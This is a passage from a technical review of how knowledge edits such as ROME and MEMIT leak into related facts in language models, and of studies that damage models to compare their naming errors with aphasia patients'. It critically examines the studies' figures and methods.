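This rescaling, called whitening, shrinks the directions that the layer's keys commonly share and stretches the rare ones. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses it to analyse long series of edits. Because $C$ is symmetric, $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$ is the ordinary inner product of the two whitened keys, so

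$$s(k) = \frac{\tilde{k}_*^{\top}\tilde{k}}{\|\tilde{k}_*\|^2} = \frac{\|\tilde{k}\|}{\|\tilde{k}_*\|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The change in output is proportional to this overlap. Suppose that keys had only two dimensions and were already whitened, with $k_* = (1, 0)$:

| Key | Share of the change it receives |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 100% |
| (0.98, 0.20) | 98% |
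| (0.30, 0.95) | 30% |
| (0, 1) | 0% |

Every affected key receives a scaled copy of the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$. This leakage pushes outputs towards the edit target, so the resulting errors should be mostly intrusions.

The update comes from earlier work on image generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) points out that the update's direction, $C^{-1}k_*$, depends only on the edited key and the layer's usual keys. If the edit named Coco Chanel rather than Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, Chanel's name would leak to the same keys that Jobs's did.

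Even a modest overlap can matter if the new value is strong enough. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the edit target's score. In the unedited model, the same layer added 0.13 to the original answer's score. A key that received 30 per cent of such a change would add about 1.4, still roughly ten times the amount in the unedited model.

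The similarity between two keys before whitening can be misleading. For example, in a layer whose keys typically measure about 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, so an edit to one would not affect the other.

### Two facts about one subject

Words after the subject cannot affect its key, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" produce the same key at "Tower", and the edited layer returns the same value for both. The key can differ only if the words before the subject differ, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is".

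*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* measured this similarity for pairs of facts edited in GPT-J with MEMIT. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The similarities were computed before whitening, so they do not give the exact amount of leakage, but the first edit's lower success rate suggests that the overlap was large.

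Standard benchmarks would have missed this problem. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, averages only 1.1 facts per subject. The researchers therefore built a benchmark with 4.9 facts for each of 4,503 subjects and used it to test six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a later method related to MEMIT, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that changes individual neurons were hardly affected, but they had been less successful to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

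The first edit in a series scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. This happened because the matrix can return only one value for two edits that use the same key. That value could in principle support both answers, since ordinary enrichment puts many attributes into one state. But ROME's search for the second value optimizes only for the second answer and does nothing to preserve the first.

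*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) proposes protecting it through the values. Write $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the changes in value that two edits make, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ for the directions in which their keys act. The updates are then $r_a g_a^{\top}$ and $r_b g_b^{\top}$, and the overlap between them is a product:

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b \rangle = (r_a^{\top} r_b)\,(g_a^{\top} g_b)$$

The product is zero if either factor is zero. Two facts about one subject share nearly the same $g$, but their updates are still orthogonal if their changes in value are orthogonal. The layer then adds both changes to the subject's state, and later layers could in principle read one without the other.

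### Attention drift

Attention carries the leaked value from the subject to the end of the prompt, and Wang and colleagues found that editing changes where attention goes. They tested 1,683 edits, one at a time. Before editing, GPT-J gave the true answer to other questions about the edited subject a higher probability than the edit target 79.73 per cent of the time. After ROME, this fell to 11.94 per cent, and the average probability was 48.4 per cent for the edit target and 3.3 per cent for the true answer, similar to the results in EVOKE.

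The edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points on prompts that stated the new fact and then asked about a neighbouring subject. To find the source of this loss, the researchers copied states from the edited model into the unedited one, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer reproduced up to 4.59 points of the loss, and copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers reproduced up to 3.74. The two figures add up to more than the total because they measure the same fault at two stages. The edited MLP changes the subject's state, and attention later carries the change to the last token.

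Wang and colleagues then compared attention weights before and after editing. In each layer, they took the head whose attention from the last token to the edited subject had changed most, then summed these changes across layers. The total correlated with the edit target's probability at 0.53 for other questions about the subject and 0.55 for questions about neighbours. Changes in attention to the rest of the prompt gave lower correlations, 0.42 and 0.49. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is a few heads attending too strongly to the subject. But for other questions about the subject, a broader measure covering every head and every token had a higher correlation, 0.62, so the fault may be spread more widely across heads and tokens.

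Restoring the old attention weights is a stronger test, because it leaves the edited value in place and changes only how the model distributes its attention. When Wang and colleagues did this in ten consecutive layers, the edit target's probability fell by 54 per cent for questions about neighbours and by 89.6 per cent for other questions about the subject. The right answer's probability rose by 28.6 per cent for questions about neighbours and more than eightfold for the other questions. An eightfold rise from the 3.3 per cent above would take the right answer far beyond the 8.8 per cent it had before editing, so the experiment probably used a different selection of prompts, and the fall in the edit target's probability is the safer result.

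Their remedy adds a penalty to ROME's search for $v_*$. The penalty applies only to heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before editing, and it grows as their attention weights move away from their old values. Penalising all heads worked less well, both for the edit and for other facts.

| Model | True answer wins, unedited | After ROME | After ROME with penalty | Edit holds under paraphrase, ROME | Edit holds under paraphrase, with penalty |
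|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 92.7% | 29.4% | 47.7% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.8% | 15.1% | 34.9% | 98.8% | 96.1% |

The penalty lowers success on paraphrases by about three percentage points and leaves most of the damage in place, even in the 20-billion-parameter model. The damage may persist partly because the model has to attend to the Eiffel Tower to answer a question about it. Even with normal attention, it would read a state there in which "New York" is unusually prominent.

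### How the edit overrides the old fact

*One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excess attention, which is not merely a side effect. To find a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits, the researchers trained a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that deletes some weights in the edited layer. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 10 per cent of the layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the edit target for 82 per cent of the unseen ROME edits. In 77 per cent of cases, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's. In Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), the two figures were between 66 and 79 per cent.

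These prompts contained no hint of the original answer, so the results are good evidence that most of the original facts were still in the model. This fits the formula, since ROME replaces the output for $k_*$ in only one layer, and unmodified models can often retrieve a fact in more than one way.

The evidence about attention is less direct. The researchers split the edit target's score into contributions from each layer. After the edited layer, the MLPs' contributions followed much the same course for new facts as for original ones, while attention's contributions rose sharply. The mask removed this rise. When the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. Some edits therefore succeeded without the masked weights, which the researchers describe as necessary for editing. The mask may also work on different edits simply because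 every edit to a layer uses the same $C^{-1}$, which could concentrate the changes in the same columns of the matrix whatever happens later in attention.

Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the contributions of attention and MLPs before and after editing in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. After ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer. But they also found that the MLPs helped attention suppress the original answer, whereas *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that the later MLPs work much as they did before editing. Cao and colleagues used only 120 edits from each of two datasets, and their method measures contributions without intervening on the model, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

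An edited fact can also emerge at an unusual layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a ROME edit that changes Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, the logit lens first showed signs of South Africa at layer 39, and "South" became the top prediction three layers later. After the edit, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. The edited model presumably skipped some of the processing that normally produces a birthplace, though one example can't establish a rule.

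### When the original answer returns

If an edited model still stores the original fact, the right prompt might bring it back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* tested three kinds of text placed before the question: a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, and a question that contained it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often an edited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then gave the original answer.

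| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Without the added text, nearly all these edits had worked, including every AlphaEdit edit tested with the Wikipedia summaries.

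The percentages are weak evidence of how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test set only from prompts that had already brought the original answer back. They found these prompts by editing each fact with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and trying the three kinds of text. They did not use AlphaEdit or PMET to select prompts, which makes the high rates for those two methods more striking.

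All three kinds of text also name or describe the original answer. If the text repeats "French", the model may output "French" by copying, whether or not it still associates the subject with French. A useful control would put a different wrong answer, such as "Spanish", in the added text. If the model then answered "Spanish" about as often as it had answered "French", copying would explain the errors better than a return to the original fact.

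#### The heads that bring it back

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* also traced these failures by patching between runs with and without the added text. In early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, although the original answer still ranked below it there. In later layers, the text made the state at the end of the prompt favour the original answer, which certain attention heads wrote into that state.

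Switching off those heads weakened the reversion but did not stop it. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the original answer's average probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent, while the new answer's rose only from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The largest change was in Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) edited with MEMIT, where the original answer fell from 57.5 to 32.4 per cent and the new one rose from 12.2 to 26.1 per cent, but even there the original answer remained more probable.

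The researchers think these heads contain the original knowledge. They broke each head's output matrix into directions and picked the few that most raised the original answer. Under the logit lens, these directions together often gave the original answer and rarely the new one, partly because they were chosen for raising the original answer. The heads also could have read that answer from the added text, and its low rank at the subject suggests that they did. Checking whether the heads attend to the added text or to the subject would help settle this.

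A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 models to withhold facts about 26 subjects, then used an automatic search to find strings of characters that made the models answer again. Attention heads in later layers again carried the answer. Removing the strongest tenth of the directions identified in those heads lowered the answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent. The strings need not contain the answer, so copying is a less likely explanation, but the test covered only 50 prompts.

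Later attention therefore carries the new answer in intrusions and the original answer in reversions. Finding that a late attention head delivered the wrong name does not show which kind of error occurred, or whether the subject's state also contributed to it.

### Damage to neighbouring facts

The leakage formula implies that facts whose keys are close to the edited fact's key should be affected most. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J with a benchmark of related facts. If an edit moves an athlete to a new team, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so. But the edits turned right answers into wrong ones for 64.7 per cent of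 the facts that should have stayed the same.

The damage was greater when the keys of these facts were closer to the edited key, and when many of these keys were close to one another. Huang and colleagues describe both patterns as correlations because they did not vary the keys. Their measure counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, so it does not separate intrusions from neighbour substitutions.

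AlphaEdit did the most damage, at 71.2 per cent, even though it protects other keys. It cannot protect the edited subject's key, because the edit has to change what that key retrieves. An athlete's nationality uses nearly the same key as the athlete's team, so editing the team can also change the nationality.

Key overlap is a less obvious explanation for damage at long range. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) followed chains of connected facts outward from an updated fact and found that correct answers still became wrong five links away. This distant damage lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest instruction-tuned model was least affected.

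#### Representation shattering

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an edit harms facts nobody meant to change by distorting how the model arranges its internal states for related entities. In Llama 3.1, for example, the states for the twelve months form a ring.

They tested the idea on a two-layer model trained from scratch on invented facts about 2,048 entities. The entities were arranged in three rings, each containing all of them in a different order. Each fact stated which entity was one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The trained model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, and its internal states formed matching rings.

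Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was next to the old one on the ring, by about 67 points when it was two places away, and by about 75 when it was three or four places away. Accuracy on facts about the other two rings fell almost as much. Correcting a fact the model had learned wrongly also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average.

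To measure the distortion, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities' states before and after the edit, in tables $D_{\varnothing}$ and $D_*$, and calculated

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_{\varnothing}\|_F}{\|D_{\varnothing}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For edits to neighbouring positions, $R$ averaged 1.8, and for positions two places apart it was about 22. Among the corrective edits, $R$ accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy.

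Doubling every distance would give $R = 1$ even though the ring kept its shape, so part of a high $R$ could come from longer vectors. However, Nishi and colleagues' maps of the edited states do show broken rings. The leakage formula suggests why distance matters. Moving an answer further round the ring probably needs a larger change in value, $v_* - Wk_*$, and a larger change also shifts the output for every overlapping key by more.

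They also tested the idea on an ordinary model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the calendar, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August. The further the new answers were from the true ones, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. A single false fact about a person would presumably do much less damage than 36 contradictory edits about twelve months.

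Nishi and colleagues did not report which wrong answers the models gave. These errors would be easy to classify on a ring, because each wrong answer lies a known number of places from the right one. If most were one or two places away, the model would still have located the answer approximately. If they were spread evenly around the ring, the model would have lost the order entirely.

### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

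Even if editing one layer changes a fact, the fact may not have been stored there, and errors after the edit may not show how the model organises stored facts. Meng and colleagues used the success of edits as evidence of where facts are stored. Causal tracing had pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and ROME worked best in the same place. They took the match as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts.

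Both results were averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how much each layer mattered in causal tracing and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. If editing succeeds where a fact is stored, the two measures should be positively correlated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

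ROME achieved 99 per cent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little room for edits to work better where the fact was stored. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and edit success when they scored the edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset.

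They also changed the task to resemble causal tracing more closely, for example by erasing a fact, or by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Across these variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, that training happens to put it in some of them, and that an edit can override what other layers contribute.

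This result is consistent with causal tracing, which identifies the states that carry the information in an unmodified model, not where a change will be most effective. Hase and colleagues also credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, which on average is a better place for a ROME edit than other tokens.

#### Edits that work in the wrong place

Later work shows how an edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recall. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) patched single directions of an MLP's activity, and some of these patches made a model much more confident in a false answer. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that was causally disconnected from the output, or when they patched the MLP's entire activity. These patches had apparently created a new route to the answer instead of using the model's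 normal one.

The paper also shows that a rank-one edit such as ROME's is roughly equivalent to an intervention on one direction. It therefore predicts that such edits exist in any MLP layer between two components that pass the relevant information along, whether or not that layer recalls the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, also conclude that a successful edit to a model's internal states is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location and applied it to a case where the evidence for one set of locations had looked strong. The best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the same behaviour.

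If "New York" wrongly appears in the output after a ROME edit at layer 5, this substitution error does not show that the model had stored the Eiffel Tower's location at that layer. Patching between the edited and unedited models can still show which states carry the wrong answer to the output, because it tests the edit's effect rather than where the original fact was stored.

Knowing where an edit takes effect has not been enough to prevent intrusions either. Cao and colleagues steered the attention layers that had promoted the new answer in their edited models. On CounterFact, the steered models gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts 91 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 80 or 81 per cent for ROME. But on a harder set of edits to well-known facts, they kept their other answers about the same subject only about a third of the time, compared with 27 per cent for ROME in GPT-2 XL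 and 53 per cent in Llama 2.

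## Damaging language models and scoring them like patients

Edits and steering vectors push a model in a chosen direction. To tell which errors come from that push and which any disturbance would cause, researchers need to know how a model fails when the damage has no chosen direction. The best evidence comes from several groups who, for other purposes, damaged language models, gave them tests designed for people with aphasia, and compared the models' errors with those of patients.

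### Noise in one layer at a time

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published the largest of these experiments, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They used LLaVA 1.6, whose language model has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. They damaged one layer at a time, left the vision encoder intact, and asked the model to name each drawing in the Philadelphia Naming Test with one word.

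The damage multiplied each affected weight by a random factor:

$$w' = w\,(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The researchers varied the layer, the share of its units affected (10 to 100 per cent) and the noise level $\sigma$ (1.1 to 2.0). They ran each of the 4,000 resulting settings with 50 random seeds, which determined the affected units and the noise. A weight changes sign when $\varepsilon$ falls below −1. This happens to about 18 per cent of affected weights even at the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 1.1$, and to about 31 per cent at $\sigma = 2$. But the average of $w'$ is still $w$, so the original signal persists under the noise. The damage therefore resembles the weakened signal in Dell's model of aphasia.

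The next table covers all 37 million responses, including those to drawings that the undamaged model could not name.

| Response | Share of all responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.9% | |
| No response | 27.2% | |
| Nonword error | 21.1% | "sassd" for a tractor |
| Unrelated error | 6.5% | "ideas" for a tractor |
| Semantic error | 2.3% | "corn" for peas |
| Formal error | 2.1% | "pair" for a pear |
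| Mixed error | 1.0% | "pencil" for a pen |

Only about a fifth of the errors were real words. Most semantic errors came from damage to layers 17 to 29, when the noise affected half of a layer's units. Damage to layers 0 to 9 mostly left the model without a usable answer. In the last ten layers, increasing damage turned correct answers first into semantic errors and then into nonwords.

Average accuracy was 20 per cent with damage to layer 0 and 72 per cent with damage to layer 39. Position probably explains part of this difference, since a fault in layer 0 passes through 39 more layers before the model answers. So the layer that produces the most semantic errors when damaged may not be the one that selects words by meaning.

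Formal errors reached about 8 per cent of responses at the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of 38 per cent among patients whose errors were mainly formal. When the researchers rescored the responses with a stricter test of what counts as a word, their overall share fell from 2.1 to 1.3 per cent. Nonwords that shared some sound with the target were more common, but only about a third of them kept at least half of its sounds. Of the mixed errors that still passed the sound test after rescoring, 99.6 per cent did so only because they shared one sound with the target at the start or end of the word. Most were semantic errors that happened to share a sound.

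A neural classifier did the original scoring. Yang and colleagues trained it on 3,160 responses labelled by experts. They report 89 per cent agreement with experts, also on 3,160 responses. If these are the same responses, the classifier may agree with experts less on new ones.

### Matching individual patients

For each of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke, Yang and colleagues searched for the model damage that best reproduced the person's counts in the seven categories. They treated a category as matched if the model's count was within two standard deviations of the patient's, where the standard deviation measured how much counts varied between two sittings of the test. Their main result is that the best damage matched at least six categories for 97.8 per cent of patients and all seven for 79.5 per cent.

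This tolerance is wide for some categories. Nonword counts could differ by 23 out of 175 responses, but patients produced only 14 nonwords on average, so a setting that produced none would match the average patient in that category.

The size of the search flatters the result further. Suppose that only one setting in a thousand would match a certain patient by luck. If the settings were independent, a search through 4,000 of them would still find a match with probability

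$$1 - 0.999^{4000} \approx 98\%$$

Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the search had fewer independent chances than this, but the researchers could also choose among 50 seeds for each setting. The next table shows how much the match rate depends on the choice.

| Damage compared with each patient | Patients matched in at least six of seven categories |
|---|---|
| Best setting and seed | 97.8% |
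| Best setting within one seed, averaged over seeds | 90.9% |
| Chosen setting, median result across seeds | 55.8% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% |
| Best of five artificial profiles | 25.8% |
| One random setting | 13.4% |

Even the 55.8 per cent comes from settings that the researchers chose after seeing the patients' scores. A stricter test would choose the settings using half the pictures and check them on the other half.

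The fairest comparison gives both the real damaged models and the artificial profiles five attempts. The real models matched 34.9 per cent of patients, while artificial profiles with similar error rates matched 25.8 per cent, so the combinations of errors in the damaged models seem to resemble those in patients. But this advantage disappeared under a looser standard that required only five matching categories, where the real models matched 62.7 per cent of patients and the artificial profiles 63.4 per cent.

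It is also unclear what the artificial profiles control for. The main text describes drawing each category's count independently, which destroys the correlations between categories, but the supplement describes a method that preserves them. If the main text is right, the seven counts need not add up to 175, and some profiles would be impossible for any patient. That would exaggerate the real models' advantage over the artificial profiles.

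The most important result for inferring causes from errors is that different damage can produce the same profile. One patient's scores matched at least six categories under both mild noise in 10 per cent of layer 10 and stronger noise in 30 per cent of layer 34. Restricting the damage to the units most active during naming made almost no difference to the match rate. Yang and colleagues' later paper cites a companion study that recovered damage settings from error profiles, but these examples suggest that a profile does not always point to only one kind of damage.

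### Failing on the same pictures

A damaged model could make the same number of semantic errors as a patient but on different pictures. In their follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang and colleagues therefore compared error rates picture by picture. They used the same model and 88 patients, most of whom had taken the test many times. They also separated nonwords that sound like the target from neologisms, which do not.

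For each category, they ranked the 175 pictures by how often patients gave that kind of response, ranked them again for the damaged model, and correlated the two rankings.

| Response | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated error | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Mixed error | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Sound-related nonword | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
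| Semantic error | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Formal error | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Neologism | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the two low correlations to the way LLaVA builds its answers from tokens, which reflect how often letter sequences occur, with no stage that assembles sounds. It can confuse "cat" with "dog" because their meanings are close, but it has no list of words that sound like "cat". They therefore expected the model to share patients' weak points on errors that arise from competition between meanings, but not on formal errors or neologisms. They present the result as independent evidence that people retrieve words in two steps, since LLaVA, unlike Dell's model, was not built with those steps in mind.

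The July study had already found that formal errors were scarce, so the prediction about them was not entirely blind. Their rarity alone does not explain the low correlation, because the model's rates for each picture were almost identical between two halves of the seeds.

#### What the nonwords suggest

Dell's model places nonwords in the second step. If the missing sound stage explains the low correlations, sound-related nonwords might be expected to have a low correlation too, but theirs was 0.35. The researchers had left this prediction open. Yang and colleagues conclude that how prone a picture is to nonwords depends on how firmly the speaker retrieves its meaning, and that formal errors depend on which words sound similar.

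A simpler explanation is that some pictures are harder to name than others. A stethoscope is hard for both patients and the model, so both make more errors of many kinds on it. The researchers suggest that patients and the model produce nonwords on the same pictures through different mechanisms, and their data support this, since patients produced more nonwords for longer words and the model did not. Apart from giving no response, the most common error on a picture was never the same for patients and the model.

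Difficulty might also explain much of the other correlations. Formal errors could be an exception because they depend on how many similar-sounding neighbours a word has, which has little to do with the model. Short, easy words such as "cat" have many and "stethoscope" has hardly any, so formal errors need not be most frequent on the hardest pictures. A better test would exclude correct answers and calculate, for each picture, the share of errors that were semantic, formal or nonwords. If those shares still correlated for some categories and not others, general difficulty could not be the whole explanation.

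The categories also differ less than a count of six against two suggests. The statistically significant correlations account for only about 10 to 25 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The interval for semantic errors overlaps those for formal errors and neologisms. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 at layer 19, although choosing the best of 40 layers inflates that figure.

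A more serious problem appears in the supplement. When Yang and colleagues ran LLaVA through a second software implementation, written to test four other vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each, only one or two categories correlated. In those four models, over nine in ten errors were unrelated words and almost none were semantic. Accuracy still correlated with patients' accuracy, at 0.21 to 0.27 under the best settings. The pattern of six categories against two therefore depends on software details that the researchers have yet to isolate.

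#### What a missing stage can show

Even a reliable difference would not show that sound encoding is a separate step in people. LLaVA has no sound stage, but it also has no speech movements, hearing or experience of conversation, and any of these could affect which pictures produce formal errors. Aphasia provides stronger evidence because brain damage can affect either step separately, while a model without a sound stage can only show the effects of damage to the first step.

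Yang and colleagues propose adding a sound component trained on speech. If patients and the model then made formal errors on the same pictures, and the other correlations stayed the same, the sound component would be the likely cause of the match. Researchers could also damage that component alone.

### How the probabilities change

Yang and colleagues also examined how the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. Their main measure, spectral flatness, divides the geometric mean of the probabilities by their ordinary mean:

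$$\mathrm{SF} = \frac{\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)^{1/K}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k}$$

Flatness is 1 when all $K$ probabilities are equal and approaches 0 when one token dominates. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 41 per cent and eight others share the rest equally, flatness is 0.40.

| Response | Average flatness |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 |
| Semantic error | 0.39 |
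| Mixed error | 0.39 |
| Unrelated error | 0.59 |
| Formal error | 0.65 |
| No response | 0.70 |
| Sound-related nonword | 0.75 |
| Neologism | 0.83 |

This order would be expected if mild damage leaves a few related words as likely candidates and severe damage leaves no clear favourite. However, the paper describes the measurement inconsistently. In the main text it covers all of the roughly 32,000 tokens, but in the supplement it covers only the ten most probable. A distribution can look flat across its top ten tokens and still give almost no probability to the rest.

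The averages may not describe individual errors either. One passage describes averaging over the responses in each category, but the formula averages over whole settings in which that error was the most common. Most answers from a mildly damaged model are still correct, so the 0.39 for semantic errors could partly reflect the model's confidence in its correct answers.

The shape of the distribution does not identify most types of error. The researchers used a classifier to predict the category from flatness and five similar measures, and it recognised correct answers, neologisms and missing responses. It never recognised semantic, mixed, formal or unrelated errors, or sound-related nonwords, because their distributions overlapped too much.

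### Less resemblance in written language

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged five text-only models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero, then prompted the model to describe scenes, repeat phrases and answer questions about words and sentences. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check over 112,000 outputs for symptoms such as unclear meaning or repetition, and to apply the same checklist to 6,000 texts transcribed from human speech, a sixth of them from people without aphasia.

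| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic text | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a subset of texts scored by speech-language specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

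Some of the gap arises because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. Penalising repetition removed the loops in some tests. The automatic scoring is another weakness, because details of individual symptoms changed when a different model did the scoring. But Roll and colleagues found the same broad contrast when they compared the models only with people telling stories.

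The two groups' conclusions are less contradictory than they seem. Yang and colleagues searched for the damage that best matched each patient on a test that allows only one-word answers, which cannot reveal a repetition loop, an unfinished story or a drift off topic. Roll and colleagues also found that some damage resembled some types of aphasia when they selected for resemblance, but the similarity was small compared with the differences across all the damage they tried.

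The kind of damage matters too. Setting a matrix to zero removes its contribution, and the residual stream carries the rest of the state forward. Multiplying weights by large random factors also adds false signals. This may help to explain why damaging a single layer badly disrupted Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model but produced no detectable symptoms in a 7-billion-parameter model that Roll and colleagues tested. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, when Yang and colleagues used noise, they matched at least six categories for about 81 per cent of patients, compared with 54 to 56 per cent when they removed weights or set them to zero.

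### Conflicting maps of the layers

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used brain damage to interpret damage to LLaVA. Using data from 214 patients, they fitted a statistical model that uses the proportion of each type of naming error to predict which brain areas are damaged. They then entered the damaged LLaVA's errors into this statistical model as if they were a patient's, and compared the predicted brain damage with the average damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's.

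In 67 per cent of the naming conditions, the predicted damage resembled these five patients' damage more than that of five random patients. The correlation improved by only 0.013 on average, though by 0.071 for sentence completion.

A result above chance is expected even if the language model has nothing in common with a brain. The prediction depends only on the error profile, and the comparison patients have nearly the same profile and also helped train the statistical model. Any profile within the human range, even one a researcher makes up, should usually do better than random patients. The test therefore supports a link between people's errors and their brain damage much more directly than a link between brain areas and the language model's layers.

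The study is still useful for comparing layers, because it used the same LLaVA model and noise formula as Yang and colleagues. It found the most semantic errors after damage to layers 8 to 20, not 17 to 29. The earliest layers were fairly robust, whereas damaging them did the most harm in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Fridriksson and colleagues appear to have included much weaker noise, starting at $\sigma = 0.1$, and they scored the responses with a different system. Neither difference clearly explains the disagreement.

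| Study | Models | Damage | Scoring | Damage that produces most semantic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6 | Noise throughout one layer | Classifier, seven categories | Layers 17–29 of 40 |
| Fridriksson and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6 | Noise throughout one layer | Automatic system, seven categories | Layers 8–20 of 40 |
| Roll and colleagues | Five small text models | Zeros in one matrix | Gemini, 21 symptoms | First half of the layers |

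In the small text models, symptoms related to sound and fluency peaked later, about 60 per cent of the way through the layers. However, the researchers scaled each symptom to its own highest value, and sound-related symptoms averaged only 0.2 per cent, so their peak may reflect only a few cases. The maps are too inconsistent to trace a semantic error to a particular layer.

#### Chosen units and random ones

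In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared targeted damage with random damage of the same size. They trained two related text models, OLMo and OLMoE, on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They then identified the units that contributed most to this training and, in the original models, overwrote up to 2 per cent of them with random weights.

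Targeted damage lowered scores on a clinical language test more than random damage did. OLMo still replied politely to "How are you today?" after random damage, but it answered "You are not an AI model" after damage to the units linked to Wernicke's aphasia.

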